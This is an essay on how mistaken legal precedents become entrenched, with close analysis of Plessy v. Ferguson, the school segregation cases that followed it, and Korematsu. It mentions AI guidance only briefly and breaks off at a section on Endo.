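# How mistaken precedents become entrenched: Plessy, Korematsu and case-based guidance for AI

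## What binding precedent is and when a ruling counts as mistaken

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow or must at least consider. Precedents make up much of the law in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States. Whole fields, including contract and trusts, grew mainly out of judges' decisions in particular disputes, and legislation came later and covered only parts of them. The practice of following earlier decisions is called stare decisis.

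Courts that follow binding precedent sometimes decide wrongly, and the wrong decision then shapes later ones. The usual examples are two American rulings, *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation, and *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A similar question about how mistakes carry forward now arises for AI systems, because people have begun to guide them with past cases and the decisions recorded for them.

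### How a precedent binds

People usually feel free to reconsider their own past choices, but courts treat earlier decisions as binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains the difference through two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority when the circumstances behind it (who the judges were, how much time and evidence they had) give good reason to believe it correct. Common-law precedents have practical authority, which means that they help make the law what it is, so later courts must apply them even if the judges find them unconvincing.

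Stare decisis is vertical when a higher court's decisions bind a lower court, and horizontal when a court is bound by its own earlier decisions. The vertical duty is strict, and the Heritage Foundation's *Stare Decisis 101* quotes a description of it as "an inflexible rule that admits of no exception". The horizontal duty is looser. Most appeal courts may overrule their own decisions under some conditions, though they generally require the earlier decision to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. An apex court, the highest in its legal system, has only the horizontal duty. The source of that duty is disputed for the U.S. Supreme Court. Fallon (2001) located it as much in unwritten norms of constitutional practice as in the written Constitution. Hoyer (2026) takes the Court's 2022 abortion ruling, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, as the baseline for how the justices practise horizontal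 stare decisis today.

Only part of a judgment binds. Suppose a country's highest court rules that a landlord may keep the deposit of a tenant who leaves without written notice, and adds in passing that the landlord could have kept the tenant's furniture too. The ruling on the deposit is the holding, the part the court needed to decide the case. The remark about the furniture is a dictum, which later courts may ignore. Separating the two takes work in practice, because judges rarely state their holding in a fixed form of words, and later lawyers have to work out how general it is. In one well-known case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the bottle of ginger beer was a beverage, but it was also a consumable and an article for human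 use, and each description gives a holding that covers a different range of cases.

A later court that does not want to apply the deposit ruling has three ways round it:

- **Distinguishing** means declining to apply a precedent because the new case differs in a relevant way: a judge orders a landlord to return the deposit of a tenant who left without notice because the building had burned down.
- **Narrowing** means reading the holding more tightly for future cases: a court announces that the deposit ruling covers only leases of a year or longer, like the lease in the original dispute.
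- **Overruling** means declaring that the earlier holding is no longer law: the highest court decides that landlords must return deposits with or without notice, and that its earlier ruling no longer stands.

Distinguishing and narrowing overlap, since a court that makes an exception to a rule leaves a narrower rule. Even the lowest courts may distinguish or narrow a precedent, but a court can never overrule the court above it. A court also may not distinguish or narrow a precedent on a ground that implies the earlier judges got it wrong. The judge in the example has to rely on the fire. If she simply thinks the deposit ruling was unfair from the start, and her case is otherwise the same, she must apply it.

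A legal system can follow precedent without making wrong rulings binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some disputes have no single right answer in law, because the reasons on each side are equal or cannot be compared. A court that picks one of the permissible answers makes no mistake but still changes the law, so a doctrine limited to correct decisions would still make that choice binding. Common lawyers often assume that the doctrine must cover incorrect decisions too, because they think a correct decision only states what the law already required, and a duty to follow it would add nothing to the duty to apply the law. Common-law systems did make mistaken rulings binding, and gave some courts a limited power to overrule them.

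### Plessy and Korematsu

The Supreme Court decided *Plessy v. Ferguson* on May 18, 1896, by seven votes to one. Homer Plessy, whose ancestry was seven-eighths white and one-eighth Black, had taken a seat in a railway coach for white passengers and refused to move. A committee of Black citizens in New Orleans organized the test case, according to the National Archives' *Plessy v. Ferguson (1896)*. The majority held that a Louisiana law of 1890 requiring "equal but separate" railway accommodation violated neither the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, nor the Fourteenth, which guarantees the equal protection of the laws.

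The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Korematsu v. United States* on December 18, 1944, by six votes to three. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen of Japanese descent whose loyalty nobody had questioned, had stayed in San Leandro, California, after an army order excluded all persons of Japanese ancestry from the area. The Court had to decide whether the government's war powers allowed such an order. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, upheld the order "as of the time it was made" and affirmed Korematsu's conviction. He declined to rule on the detention that people faced if they obeyed.

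### Four senses of "mistaken"

Almost everyone now calls both rulings mistaken, but the word covers at least four different charges.

In the narrowest sense, a ruling is mistaken if it was wrong in law when the court made it, meaning that the legally permissible reasons, taken together, did not support the conclusion. This depends on the law of that legal system at that date. Some countries let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligent sterilisation and others do not, and courts on both sides may have read their own law correctly. Plessy was mistaken in this sense if the Fourteenth Amendment, as it stood in 1896, already forbade the Louisiana law. In its defence, the majority could cite a string of state decisions in favour of separate schools, although the one it discussed at most length, from Massachusetts, was older than the amendment. Chief Justice John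 Roberts made the same kind of criticism of Korematsu in 2018, calling it "gravely wrong the day it was decided" in a passage that the website PolicyRisk classes as dictum.

Jamal Greene, a law professor at Columbia, argues that the phrase "wrong the day they were decided" puts too much weight on independent courts and hides both the culture that produced rulings such as Plessy and the social movements that overcame them. He would treat Plessy as an ordinary product of the politics of its time, which leaves open whether better judges would have made any difference.

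A ruling can also rest on false facts. Korematsu is the clearer case. The majority accepted the military's judgment that it could not quickly separate disloyal people from loyal ones, but decades later the prosecution was found to have deliberately withheld evidence, as Macmillan's *Justices Robert Jackson, and Hugo Black, Dissent in Korematsu v. United States* notes. How far this excuses the majority is disputable, since one dissenter had already complained that the army's own report contained no reliable evidence of general disloyalty. The Plessy majority relied on a factual premise too, writing that if segregation seemed to mark Black people as inferior, this was only because they chose to see it that way. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Court rejected that premise and found that segregation in schools did psychological harm to Black children.

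Brown's wording also brings in the third sense, in which later change makes a sound ruling wrong. Tucker, in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, quotes the Court as contrasting its finding with "whatever may have been the extent of psychological knowledge" in 1896. This wording leaves it unclear whether the earlier justices had made an error or only lacked later research. It was tactful, because a court can overrule a case on grounds of change without accusing anyone. The Congressional Research Service includes abandoned legal doctrines and outdated factual assumptions among the faults that the Court may want to correct. But if segregation degraded people in 1954, it presumably degraded them in 1896 too, and what changed was mostly judges' willingness to see it. Korematsu fits this sense badly. Black had tied his holding to the conditions of 1942, so the end of the war did not undermine it.

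Finally, a ruling can be called mistaken because it is morally wrong, and people agree most on this charge. Moral wrong is separate from legal error, because a judge can be right that the law requires a cruel result. The National Constitution Center's *Plessy's place in the list of Supreme Court decisions* (2024) describes a 2009 article in which the journalist David Savage found that liberals, moderates and conservatives had different lists of the Court's worst cases. Historians and scholars nonetheless agreed on Plessy and on *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 ruling in favour of slavery, and they usually added Korematsu. Savage was reporting opinion about the Court, which is weak evidence of legal error. Graber (2012) reads Greene's article *The Anticanon* as showing that people condemn such rulings for what they believe the rulings did, rather than for unusually incompetent judging. If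 so, much of the usual verdict on Plessy and Korematsu is a moral judgment expressed in legal terms.

Proof that a court relied on false facts may justify reopening one person's conviction without changing the legal rule. An error of law calls for overruling the precedent. A moral objection alone, however strong, does not allow a lower-court judge to depart from a binding precedent.

### Stability and entrenchment

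Most precedents last because judges still think them right, or at least tolerable. A precedent that is stable only for this reason would soon be overruled if the judges with the power to do so became convinced it was wrong. An entrenched precedent would remain even then, perhaps because people had built plans and institutions on it, because other decisions rested on it, or because no suitable case ever reached a court that could overrule it. Good rulings also become entrenched, but few people have reason to notice.

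Under stare decisis, judges are supposed to keep some rulings they already believe are wrong. The argument for this is that keeping rulings in general has benefits, and each of those benefits is a reason to keep bad rulings as well as good ones.

Equal treatment is the most intuitive of these benefits, because it seems unfair that one of two people in the same legal position should win and the other lose just because they came to court in different years. This argument has real force where the law left the answer open and the first court simply chose. It is weaker than it looks where the first decision was wrong. "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. If the first litigant got more than he deserved, he was lucky, and if he got less, that is no reason to wrong the next person too.

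Predictability is a better defence of following precedent. Judges are fallible and disagree, so if each court started afresh, nobody could tell in advance what the law would require of them. When courts follow earlier decisions, people can predict the outcome and plan around it, whether the rule is correct or mistaken. A mistaken rule therefore becomes harder to remove over time, because more people have planned around it and would lose by the change. One popular version of the argument, that courts should honour the expectations their rulings create, is circular on its own, because people are entitled to expect a court to follow its past decisions only if it already has a practice of doing so or some independent reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that predictability justifies following some mistaken rulings, but that it has to be weighed against how bad the rule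 is, so courts need a power to overrule.

Precedent also saves effort, because a court that relies on an earlier answer doesn't have to work the question out again. But it will also miss whatever was wrong with that answer. In *Korematsu*, for example, the lawyers challenged the assumptions behind *Hirabayashi v. United States*, the 1943 ruling in which the Court had upheld a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry. Justice Black answered them largely by quoting that ruling.

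Finally, precedent restrains judges. A judge who must follow earlier decisions has less room to impose her own preferences, and the public has less reason to fear that the law will change whenever the judges change. But it is hard for others to tell whether a judge has correctly spotted an error or merely dislikes the result, so a rule strict enough to stop judges from discarding precedents they dislike will often also stop them from correcting mistaken ones.

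### Is "mistaken" only hindsight?

It is easy to call a ruling mistaken eighty or a hundred and thirty years later. Black anticipated this objection in 1944, when he refused to judge the army's actions with "the calm perspective of hindsight". The history of these cases' reputations gives the objection some support. *The Search for Authority* (Magliocca, 2011) reports Greene's finding that before the 1960s lawyers thought various decisions wrong but did not treat any of them as examples of what a court must never do. The special infamy of Plessy and Korematsu is therefore fairly recent, and it partly reflects the views of the people who condemned them.

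Justices dissented from both rulings at the time. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter in Plessy, predicted that it would prove as "pernicious" as Dred Scott. Three justices dissented in Korematsu, and their opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case included objections to the law, the evidence and the racism of the order. Justice Frank Murphy granted that the fear of invasion in early 1942 had been real, but found no reasonable link between that fear and the removal of a whole population. The dissenters reached their conclusions without the benefit of later events, using the same constitution and case file as their colleagues.

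The dissents in Plessy and Korematsu refute the claim that nobody at the time could have known better. They do not prove the dissenters right, since judges dissent often and many dissents are wrong. Deciding who was right requires examining the arguments themselves. The dissents are also compatible with Greene's causal claim that courts mostly move with the politics around them, since seven of the eight justices who voted in 1896, and six of nine in 1944, accepted what much of the country then accepted.

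## How separate but equal was adopted and spread

Before Plessy, state courts had defended separate schools by reasoning that a state may separate people by race as long as it treats each race equally. The majority in Plessy applied this idea to railway coaches. Over the next thirty-one years the Supreme Court applied it to schools, without ever hearing a full argument on whether the Constitution allowed segregated public education.

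### The Louisiana law and the test case

According to Levy's *Plessy v. Ferguson 163 U.S. 537 (1896)*, Florida passed the first law requiring separate railway accommodation in 1887, and the other states of the old Confederacy had followed by the end of the century. Louisiana's Separate Car Act of 1890 told railways to run separate coaches for each race or to divide a coach with a partition. Passengers who insisted on sitting in the wrong coach, and railway officials who insisted on putting them there, faced a $25 fine or up to twenty days in jail. The act exempted street railways and nurses looking after children of the other race. The National Archives notes that the state assembly had sixteen Black members at the time and that Black residents of New Orleans protested vigorously. Railway companies also disliked such laws because they had to pay for the extra cars.

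The committee that challenged the act hired Albion Tourgée, a Republican author and politician, as its lawyer. In its first test case, in February 1892, a man named Desdunes boarded a train for Mobile, Alabama, sat in the white coach, announced that he was a man of colour and was arrested. According to Annenberg Classroom, his case ended when the Louisiana Supreme Court ruled that the state could not enforce the act against passengers crossing state lines, because only Congress may regulate interstate travel. The act still applied to journeys within Louisiana, so in June Homer Plessy bought a first-class ticket from New Orleans to Covington, in the same state, on a railway that had agreed to cooperate.

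Before Plessy could be tried, his lawyers asked the Louisiana Supreme Court to stop the trial judge, John Ferguson, from proceeding. When it refused, they appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices therefore had no trial evidence about the coaches, and Plessy's side did not argue that his assigned coach was worse than the other one. The only issue was whether a state could compel separation at all. The majority can hardly be blamed for not comparing coaches that nobody had described, but it upheld a requirement of equal accommodation without examining whether any railway met it.

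### The majority's reasoning

Justice Henry Brown, writing for the majority, dealt quickly with the Thirteenth Amendment. He relied partly on the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, in which the Court had said that an innkeeper or theatre owner who turned away Black customers was not imposing a badge of slavery on them. Brown did not discuss the difference between those choices by private owners and *Plessy*, where the state had made the choice for the owners and backed it with the threat of jail.

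Justice Brown conceded that the object of the Fourteenth Amendment was "to enforce the absolute equality of the two races before the law", but wrote that "in the nature of things" it could not have been meant to abolish distinctions of colour or to enforce social equality. He cited no authority for this limit, although the rest of the opinion depends on it. Distinguishing political from social equality allowed him to treat the Court's rulings against all-white juries as political, and to class railway coaches with schools and marriage as social.

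Brown claimed that the Court had often drawn this line before. The case he called "almost directly in point" was an 1890 ruling on a nearly identical Mississippi law. A railway company had been prosecuted for failing to provide separate cars, and the justices considered only whether the law interfered with interstate commerce, not whether it denied anyone equal protection. He also cited *Railroad Company v. Brown*, a case from the 1870s that fits his conclusion badly. It concerned a railway that was forbidden to exclude anyone from its cars on account of colour. The Court held that the company could not comply by running separate cars for Black passengers, even if those cars were just as good.

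Tourgée's side warned that if a state could separate passengers by race, it could make Black and white people walk on opposite sides of the street or paint their houses different colours. Brown answered that the police power, a state's general power to regulate for public order and welfare, extends only to reasonable laws made in good faith, and not to laws made to oppress a particular class. In judging what was reasonable, he said, a legislature could draw on "the established usages, customs, and traditions of the people", and could aim to promote their comfort and preserve the public peace.

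A segregation law could hardly fail this test, because it was judged by the customs it had been passed to enforce. The test also took no account of the Black residents of New Orleans, who were part of "the people" of Louisiana and had protested against the act before it passed. Justice Brown cited *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), in which the Court had looked beyond the wording of a San Francisco laundry ordinance and found covert discrimination against Chinese residents, but he didn't examine the Louisiana act in the same way.

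He then turned to the claim that separation stamped Black people as inferior, which he blamed on their own interpretation of the law. He argued that if a Black majority in the legislature passed the same law, white people would not accept that it made them inferior. But a law's meaning depends partly on who passes it and why, and he left out the history that gave this law its meaning. Harlan objected in dissent that everyone knew which race the act was meant to keep out.

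Finally, Brown wrote that legislation could not remove prejudice, and he rejected the idea that equal rights required "an enforced commingling of the two races". Plessy had not asked for that. The only compulsion in the case came from Louisiana's act, which required railways to separate passengers by race. If Plessy had won, the act would have been struck down and the railways would have been free to let passengers of both races sit together.

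### A school case from before the amendment

Brown discussed *Roberts v. City of Boston* at greater length than any other school case. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts delivered the opinion at the March term of 1850, according to the report reproduced in BlackPast's *Sarah C. Roberts vs. The City of Boston*, though writers often date the case to 1849. Either date is almost two decades before the Fourteenth Amendment was ratified in 1868.

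Sarah Roberts was a five-year-old Black girl in Boston, where two of the 161 primary schools were for Black children only. The nearest school to her home was 900 feet away, but the nearest one that would take her was 2,100 feet away. Her father sued for damages under a state law that protected children from unlawful exclusion from public schools. Her counsel, Charles Sumner, argued that separate schools created a caste and that a separate school could not be a true equivalent even if teachers taught the same subjects in both.

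Shaw accepted that everyone was equal before the law but denied that the law therefore had to treat everyone the same. He pointed out that men and women had different legal powers, as did adults and children. The school committee had a general power to sort pupils, and the court would not interfere if the committee used it reasonably and honestly. Sumner had warned that separation deepened prejudice. Shaw replied that prejudice "is not created by law, and probably cannot be changed by law", and Justice Brown made much the same point in Plessy forty-six years later.

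Two features of the case made it a poor guide to Plessy. The parties had agreed that the teachers in the Black school had the same pay and qualifications as those elsewhere, so Shaw was ruling on schools that both sides treated as equal in quality. More importantly, he read the Massachusetts declaration of rights as principles meant to guide legislators "rather than to limit and control them". The Fourteenth Amendment is much stronger because it prohibits states from doing certain things, so a decision that relied on the weakness of the Massachusetts declaration could not settle what the Amendment meant.

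In Brown's defense, he also cited school cases decided after the Fourteenth Amendment in Ohio, California, Indiana, New York and elsewhere, and he pointed out that Congress itself maintained separate schools in the District of Columbia. He used Roberts mainly to show that even a state with a long record of protecting Black people's political rights had accepted separate schools. By 1896 that was no longer true of Massachusetts, because its legislature had banned school segregation in 1855.

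Justice Brown's remarks about schools were also dictum, because the case concerned a railway law and he mentioned schools only as a comparison. A careful reader in 1896 could have read Plessy as upholding separate coaches within a state and assuming, without deciding, that separate schools were lawful.

### From trains back to schools

The first school case to reach the Court after *Plessy*, *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education*, did not settle that question either, although people often say it did. Wilson (2022) writes that the ruling amounted to the Court's first approval of racially segregated public schools, but the opinion is narrower than that.

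In 1897 the school board of Richmond County, Georgia, closed its only public high school for Black children, which had about sixty pupils, and used the building for primary classes. The board said it was turning away hundreds of Black children from primary schools and could not afford to teach both the primary and the high school pupils. It continued to support high schools for white children. Black parents who paid the school tax sued to stop the board from spending money on the white high schools. A trial judge barred the spending until the board provided equal facilities, but Georgia's supreme court reversed his decision.

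Their lawyer in Washington, George Edmunds, did not attack Plessy, which the school board was relying on. He argued that it supported his own clients, because it allowed separation only where both races received equal accommodation. Lawyers on both sides were now applying the railway ruling to schools, less than four years after it was decided.

In *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education* (1899), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the board. Harlan's opinion did not mention *Plessy* or any other earlier case of the Court. Someone had said at the argument that the real vice was Georgia's requirement of separate schools. The Court answered that "we need not consider that question in this case", because the parents had not raised it in their pleadings and had expressly accepted the tax for the segregated lower schools. On the remedy, the Court reasoned that closing the white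 high school would take something from white children and give nothing to Black children. It said that if the parents had asked for an order to reopen the Black high school, and had shown that the board acted out of racial hostility, "different questions might have arisen".

So Cumming did not hold that segregated schools were constitutional, but Wilson is right that it let an obvious inequality stand. That was serious, because Plessy had upheld separation on the condition of equality. The opinion ended with the remark that schools paid for by state taxes were a matter for the states, and that only "a clear and unmistakable disregard" of constitutional rights could justify federal interference. This remark later proved more useful to school authorities than the holding.

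Nine years later the Court had a chance to decide whether a state could force a private institution to segregate. Berea College in Kentucky, founded by abolitionists, taught Black and white students together. A 1904 state law made this a crime, and a court fined the college $1,000. Kentucky's highest court upheld the law as a proper use of the state's power to keep the races apart, and added almost in passing that a corporation has only the rights its state gives it.

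In *Berea College v. Kentucky* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the conviction on that second ground alone. The majority reasoned that a state could restrict its own corporations even if the same restriction would be unconstitutional for an individual teacher, so it did not need to decide about individuals. Karst (1986), in *Berea College v. Kentucky 211 U.S. 45 (1908)*, confirms that the majority addressed neither the college's claim to liberty nor state-enforced segregation as such. As a precedent, Berea College covered only corporations, but its practical effect was wider, because Kentucky's broader ruling stayed in force for Kentucky's courts and a college that wanted to keep teaching both races together had lost its case.

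Neither *Cumming* nor *Berea College* added much to the constitutional argument for segregation, but by 1914 the Court treated the basic question as settled. In *McCabe v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway Company* (1914), several Black citizens tried to block an Oklahoma railway law before it took effect. The syllabus, the official summary printed above the opinion, cites only *Plessy* for the rule that a state may require separate but equal accommodation.

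The Oklahoma law in McCabe let railways provide sleeping, dining and chair cars for white passengers only. The state's attorney general defended this by arguing that too few Black passengers wanted them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument because the right to equal protection belongs to each person and does not depend on how many others want the same thing. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Cumming, where the Court had accepted that sixty Black pupils could go without a public high school because a larger group needed the money. But the plaintiffs in McCabe lost because none of them had personally been refused a seat. The Court's reasoning about equality was therefore dictum, and Oklahoma's law went into effect.

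*Buchanan v. Warley* (1917) showed that the doctrine had a limit. Louisville, Kentucky, had barred Black people from moving into homes on mostly white blocks, and white people from moving into homes on mostly Black ones. A white owner named Buchanan agreed to sell a lot to William Warley, a Black buyer, who then refused to pay because the ordinance would stop him from living there. Buchanan sued, in another arranged test case. The Court unanimously struck down the ordinance as an interference with the right to buy and sell property, and distinguished Plessy and Berea College. It said that it had itself upheld separation in public conveyances, but that other courts of high authority had upheld separate schools, so the justices did not yet claim to have decided the school question.

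Ten years later they wrote as if the question had been settled long ago. Martha Lum, a nine-year-old American citizen of Chinese descent, went to the white school in Rosedale, Mississippi, on the first day of term, and at the noon recess the superintendent told her not to come back. Mississippi's constitution required separate schools for "the white and colored races". Her family argued in their petition that she was not "colored", that the district had no school for Chinese children, and that the white school had to take her. The family did not argue that segregation was unconstitutional. A trial judge ruled for her, but the state's supreme court reversed him, holding that "colored" meant everyone who was not white.

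Lawyers submitted *Gong Lum v. Rice* to the U.S. Supreme Court on written briefs in October 1927, and the Court decided it in November. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that a new question of this kind would need "very full argument and consideration", but he thought this was "the same question which has been many times decided". He cited fifteen decisions in support, beginning with *Roberts*, all from state courts or lower federal courts.

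Taft did not cite McCabe, and he used Cumming and Plessy in ways that their wording did not support. He quoted Cumming's closing remark about state control of schools without mentioning that the Supreme Court had declined to consider segregation in that case. He quoted the passage in Plessy that used school segregation as a comparison, and added that the railway case had posed "a more difficult question than this". Presumably he meant that, because the Court had upheld separation in the harder case, it had to do so in the easier one. He also said that the Massachusetts constitution, at issue in Roberts, contained the same guarantee of equal protection as the Fourteenth Amendment, although Shaw had denied that the Massachusetts text controlled legislators at all.

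Judges had first approved separate schools under a state constitution. The Plessy majority cited that approval to justify separate trains, and Taft then cited Plessy as authority for separate schools. Each court could rely on an earlier one that had supposedly already justified segregation. Taft came close to admitting this when he wrote that the result followed "assuming the cases above cited to be rightly decided".

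The Court did not examine the facts either. Martha Lum's petition did not include a claim that there was no Black school within reach, so the Court assumed that there was one and that it was equal.

| Case | What the Court was asked to do | What it borrowed or left unargued | What later judges could take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plessy (1896) | Stop a prosecution under a railway segregation law | Borrowed the lawfulness of separate schools from other courts; had no evidence on whether the coaches were equal | States may separate railway passengers on journeys within the state |
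| Cumming (1899) | Stop public money going to white high schools after the Black one closed | Left separate schooling unexamined, because the parents had not challenged it | A dictum that federal courts should rarely interfere with state schools |
| Berea College (1908) | Reverse a college's conviction for teaching both races together | Left open whether a state could forbid individuals to do the same | A state may require its own corporations to segregate their teaching |
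| McCabe (1914) | Block a railway segregation law before it took effect | Took Plessy as settled | A dictum that low demand does not excuse unequal facilities |
| Buchanan (1917) | Enforce a house sale despite a racial zoning ordinance | Distinguished Plessy and Berea College | Cities may not use race to decide who can occupy a home |
| Gong Lum (1927) | Admit a Chinese American girl to a white school | Treated school segregation as already decided, though the family had not challenged it | States may segregate public schools and decide which children count as white |

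### Did Plessy cause segregation?

Plessy drew little notice in 1896, when the *New York Times* reported it in a column of railway news. The justices also made little use of it at first, since the majority opinions in Cumming and Berea College do not mention it. Levy nevertheless calls it the "constitutional linchpin" of Jim Crow, the system of segregation laws in the South. This phrase describes Plessy's legal role, and it could be true even if segregation would have spread without the ruling.

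The legal historian Michael Klarman argues in *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004) that segregation would have spread even if the Court had ruled for Plessy. He thinks that the justices mostly shared the racial views of white society, and that segregation rested on custom, economic pressure and violence as much as on statutes. The Court would have had trouble enforcing that ruling in the South.

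The dates support him, particularly on schools. Boston had run separate schools for half a century before Sarah Roberts sued, without any state law requiring them. Mississippi put separate schools into its constitution in 1890. Plessy cannot have caused either. Railway segregation laws were also spreading before the Court approved them.

David Bernstein and Ilya Somin replied to Klarman in *Judicial Power and Civil Rights Reconsidered* (2004), a review of his book. They argue that Jim Crow depended on state compulsion more than he suggests. Segregation cost businesses money, so some might not have segregated by choice. By upholding segregation laws, the Court let states force them to. Striking the laws down would have made segregation more expensive and easier to escape, even if it had changed nobody's opinions.

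The cases contain good evidence for this. Railways objected to the cost of extra cars, and one of them helped Plessy bring his challenge. Louisiana's legislature thought it had to threaten railway officials with jail. Kentucky had to pass a criminal law before Berea College would stop teaching Black and white students together, and the law fined a convicted school a further $100 for every day it kept doing so. Legislatures don't usually write penalties like these for things that everyone already does. Without a law, some railways would surely have gone on segregating because white passengers demanded it, but they would have had a choice.

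Buchanan comes closest to a test, because in that case the Court ruled against segregation. Residential segregation continued anyway, partly through private agreements not to sell to Black buyers, which fits Klarman's view. Bernstein and Somin stress that cities could nonetheless no longer use ordinary zoning to segregate by race, and that Black families could buy homes that the Louisville ordinance would have closed to them. The case does not settle the dispute, because nobody can say how much more segregated American cities would have become if the ordinances had survived, but it counts against the view that the Court's rulings made no difference.

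Bernstein and Somin's argument is strongest for railways and private colleges, whose owners might have preferred not to segregate. It is weaker for public schools, because the state that wanted segregation also ran the schools. There, Plessy probably mainly affected what people could argue in court. Edmunds accepted separation in 1899 and asked only for the equality that was supposed to come with it. The Lum family asked only that Mississippi not class their daughter as "colored". Their lawyers may well have thought a direct attack on segregation was hopeless, but because they did not make one, the Court could go on treating the question as settled.

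## How Korematsu was decided and why it was left standing

During the Second World War, the Supreme Court went from approving a curfew to approving the removal of a whole population in eighteen months, whereas it had taken three decades to go from approving segregated trains to approving segregated schools. *Korematsu v. United States* then stood for almost forty years, although nobody brought the Court a similar case.

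### The curfew

On February 19, 1942, about ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. It let military commanders mark out areas "from which any or all persons may be excluded", and it named no ethnic group. Congress backed the order on March 21 by making it a crime to disobey a commander's restrictions, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Three days later Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, told German, Italian and Japanese aliens, and everyone else of Japanese ancestry, to stay at home from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. The curfew did not apply to American citizens of German or Italian descent. DeWitt also began issuing exclusion orders, eventually 108, which removed people of Japanese ancestry district by district. About 112,000 of these people lived in the three coastal states, and roughly two-thirds were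 citizens by birth.

Gordon Hirabayashi, a senior at the University of Washington, was born in Seattle and had never visited Japan. In May 1942 he stayed out after curfew and refused to report to the office that registered people for removal, because he believed that reporting would waive his rights as a citizen. A jury convicted him on both counts, and he received concurrent three-month sentences. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the curfew. It reasoned that the curfew conviction alone was enough to support the sentence, so it did not consider the other count, which concerned exclusion.

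Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that distinctions between citizens based on ancestry were "odious to a free people", but that the threat of invasion and sabotage could justify them. He asked only whether the authorities had "a rational basis" for the curfew, not whether it was necessary, and added of their decision, "Whether we would have made it is irrelevant."

That basis consisted mostly of inferences about a group. Many Japanese American children went to Japanese-language schools, many Japanese Americans counted as citizens of Japan under Japanese law, and most lived near a few large coastal cities and mixed little with white people. Stone acknowledged that American law was partly responsible for this isolation. Federal law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, and state laws stopped them from owning land. He thought such restrictions might well have strengthened their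 attachment to Japan. Stone thus treated the effects of past discrimination as a reason for more of it, much as Justice Brown in Plessy had judged a segregation law by the customs behind it.

Stone tried to limit the ruling. He wrote that the Court was deciding only on the curfew, "as applied, and at the time it was applied", and that it was "unnecessary to consider" whether the same findings would support a different order. But an Associated Press report in the Seattle Times, headlined *High Court Upholds Jap Curfew, Restores U.S. Citizenship of Red* (1943), said the Court had upheld the exclusion regulations too.

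### From curfew to exclusion

The Court had to rule on exclusion in Korematsu's case because he had been convicted only of staying in a prohibited area. Justice Black began by writing that legal restrictions on the civil rights of a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and that courts "must subject them to the most rigid scrutiny", a principle that later courts often quoted. He added that public necessity might sometimes justify such restrictions, but racial antagonism never could. According to Oxford University Press (2013), this was the first time the Court had announced a heightened standard for racial discrimination by the government.

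Black announced a strict test, but he applied the lenient one from Hirabayashi and did not examine the army's evidence closely. He conceded that exclusion from one's home was "a far greater deprivation" than a curfew, and said that nothing short of the "gravest imminent danger" could justify either. However, he required only that the military authorities believe in such a danger, and he accepted that they did. He then repeated Stone's statement that the Court could not "reject as unfounded" the army's judgment that there were disloyal people it could not quickly identify.

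Black also relied on Hirabayashi for more than the Court had decided in it. Gordon Hirabayashi had not disputed that a curfew was a suitable precaution if the danger was real, since sabotage is easiest in the dark. Black simply asserted that exclusion had the same "definite and close relationship" to preventing sabotage. He did not mention Stone's warning that the findings might not support other orders. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that the Court now claimed to have decided in 1943 what it had then said it was not deciding.

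In Black's defence, exclusion is a short step from curfew if the lenient test is correct. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote separately that he could not see why the reasoning that supported the curfew did not also support the exclusion order. If judges ask only whether officials had some rational basis, a fear of unidentified saboteurs can justify a harsh measure as easily as a mild one. Under rigid scrutiny, the government should have needed a stronger case for driving people from their homes than for keeping them indoors at night. The mistake therefore began in Hirabayashi, from which no justice had dissented.

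Black refused to use hindsight against the army, but he defended the exclusion with evidence from investigations made after it. He noted that about five thousand American citizens of Japanese ancestry had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and renounce allegiance to the Japanese emperor, and that several thousand evacuees had asked to go to Japan. Some of them may have done so because the government had forced them from their homes.

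The last part of the opinion dealt with detention. Korematsu could not legally have moved inland, because an order of March 27 had forbidden people of Japanese ancestry to leave the military area. The exclusion order of May 3 forbade them to remain in his part of it unless they reported to an "assembly center", where the army held them under guard. His lawyers argued that the orders formed a single program, which the Court had to judge as a whole. Black replied that the conviction was only for remaining in the area, and that it would be "time enough" to consider detention when the government applied a detention order to Korematsu. Justice Owen Roberts pointed out in dissent that the army had already taken him to an assembly center. Black also wrote that the exclusion order would be valid even if it could not be separated from the assembly centers, because removing people by force always involves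 some restraint.

Korematsu upheld removal and, at most, the confinement needed to carry it out. It did not decide whether the government could keep citizens in the longer-term relocation centers. Because the Court considered the curfew, the removal and the detention one at a time, it never had to decide whether the program as a whole was constitutional. People often describe the ruling more broadly, as upholding the camps. Fisher (2023), in *Supreme Court Errors That Persist*, writes that the Court supported detention camps, and Root, in *What the Japanese Internment Case Teaches About Judicial Deference to Presidential Power*, describes the ruling in similar terms.

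### Endo and the end of detention

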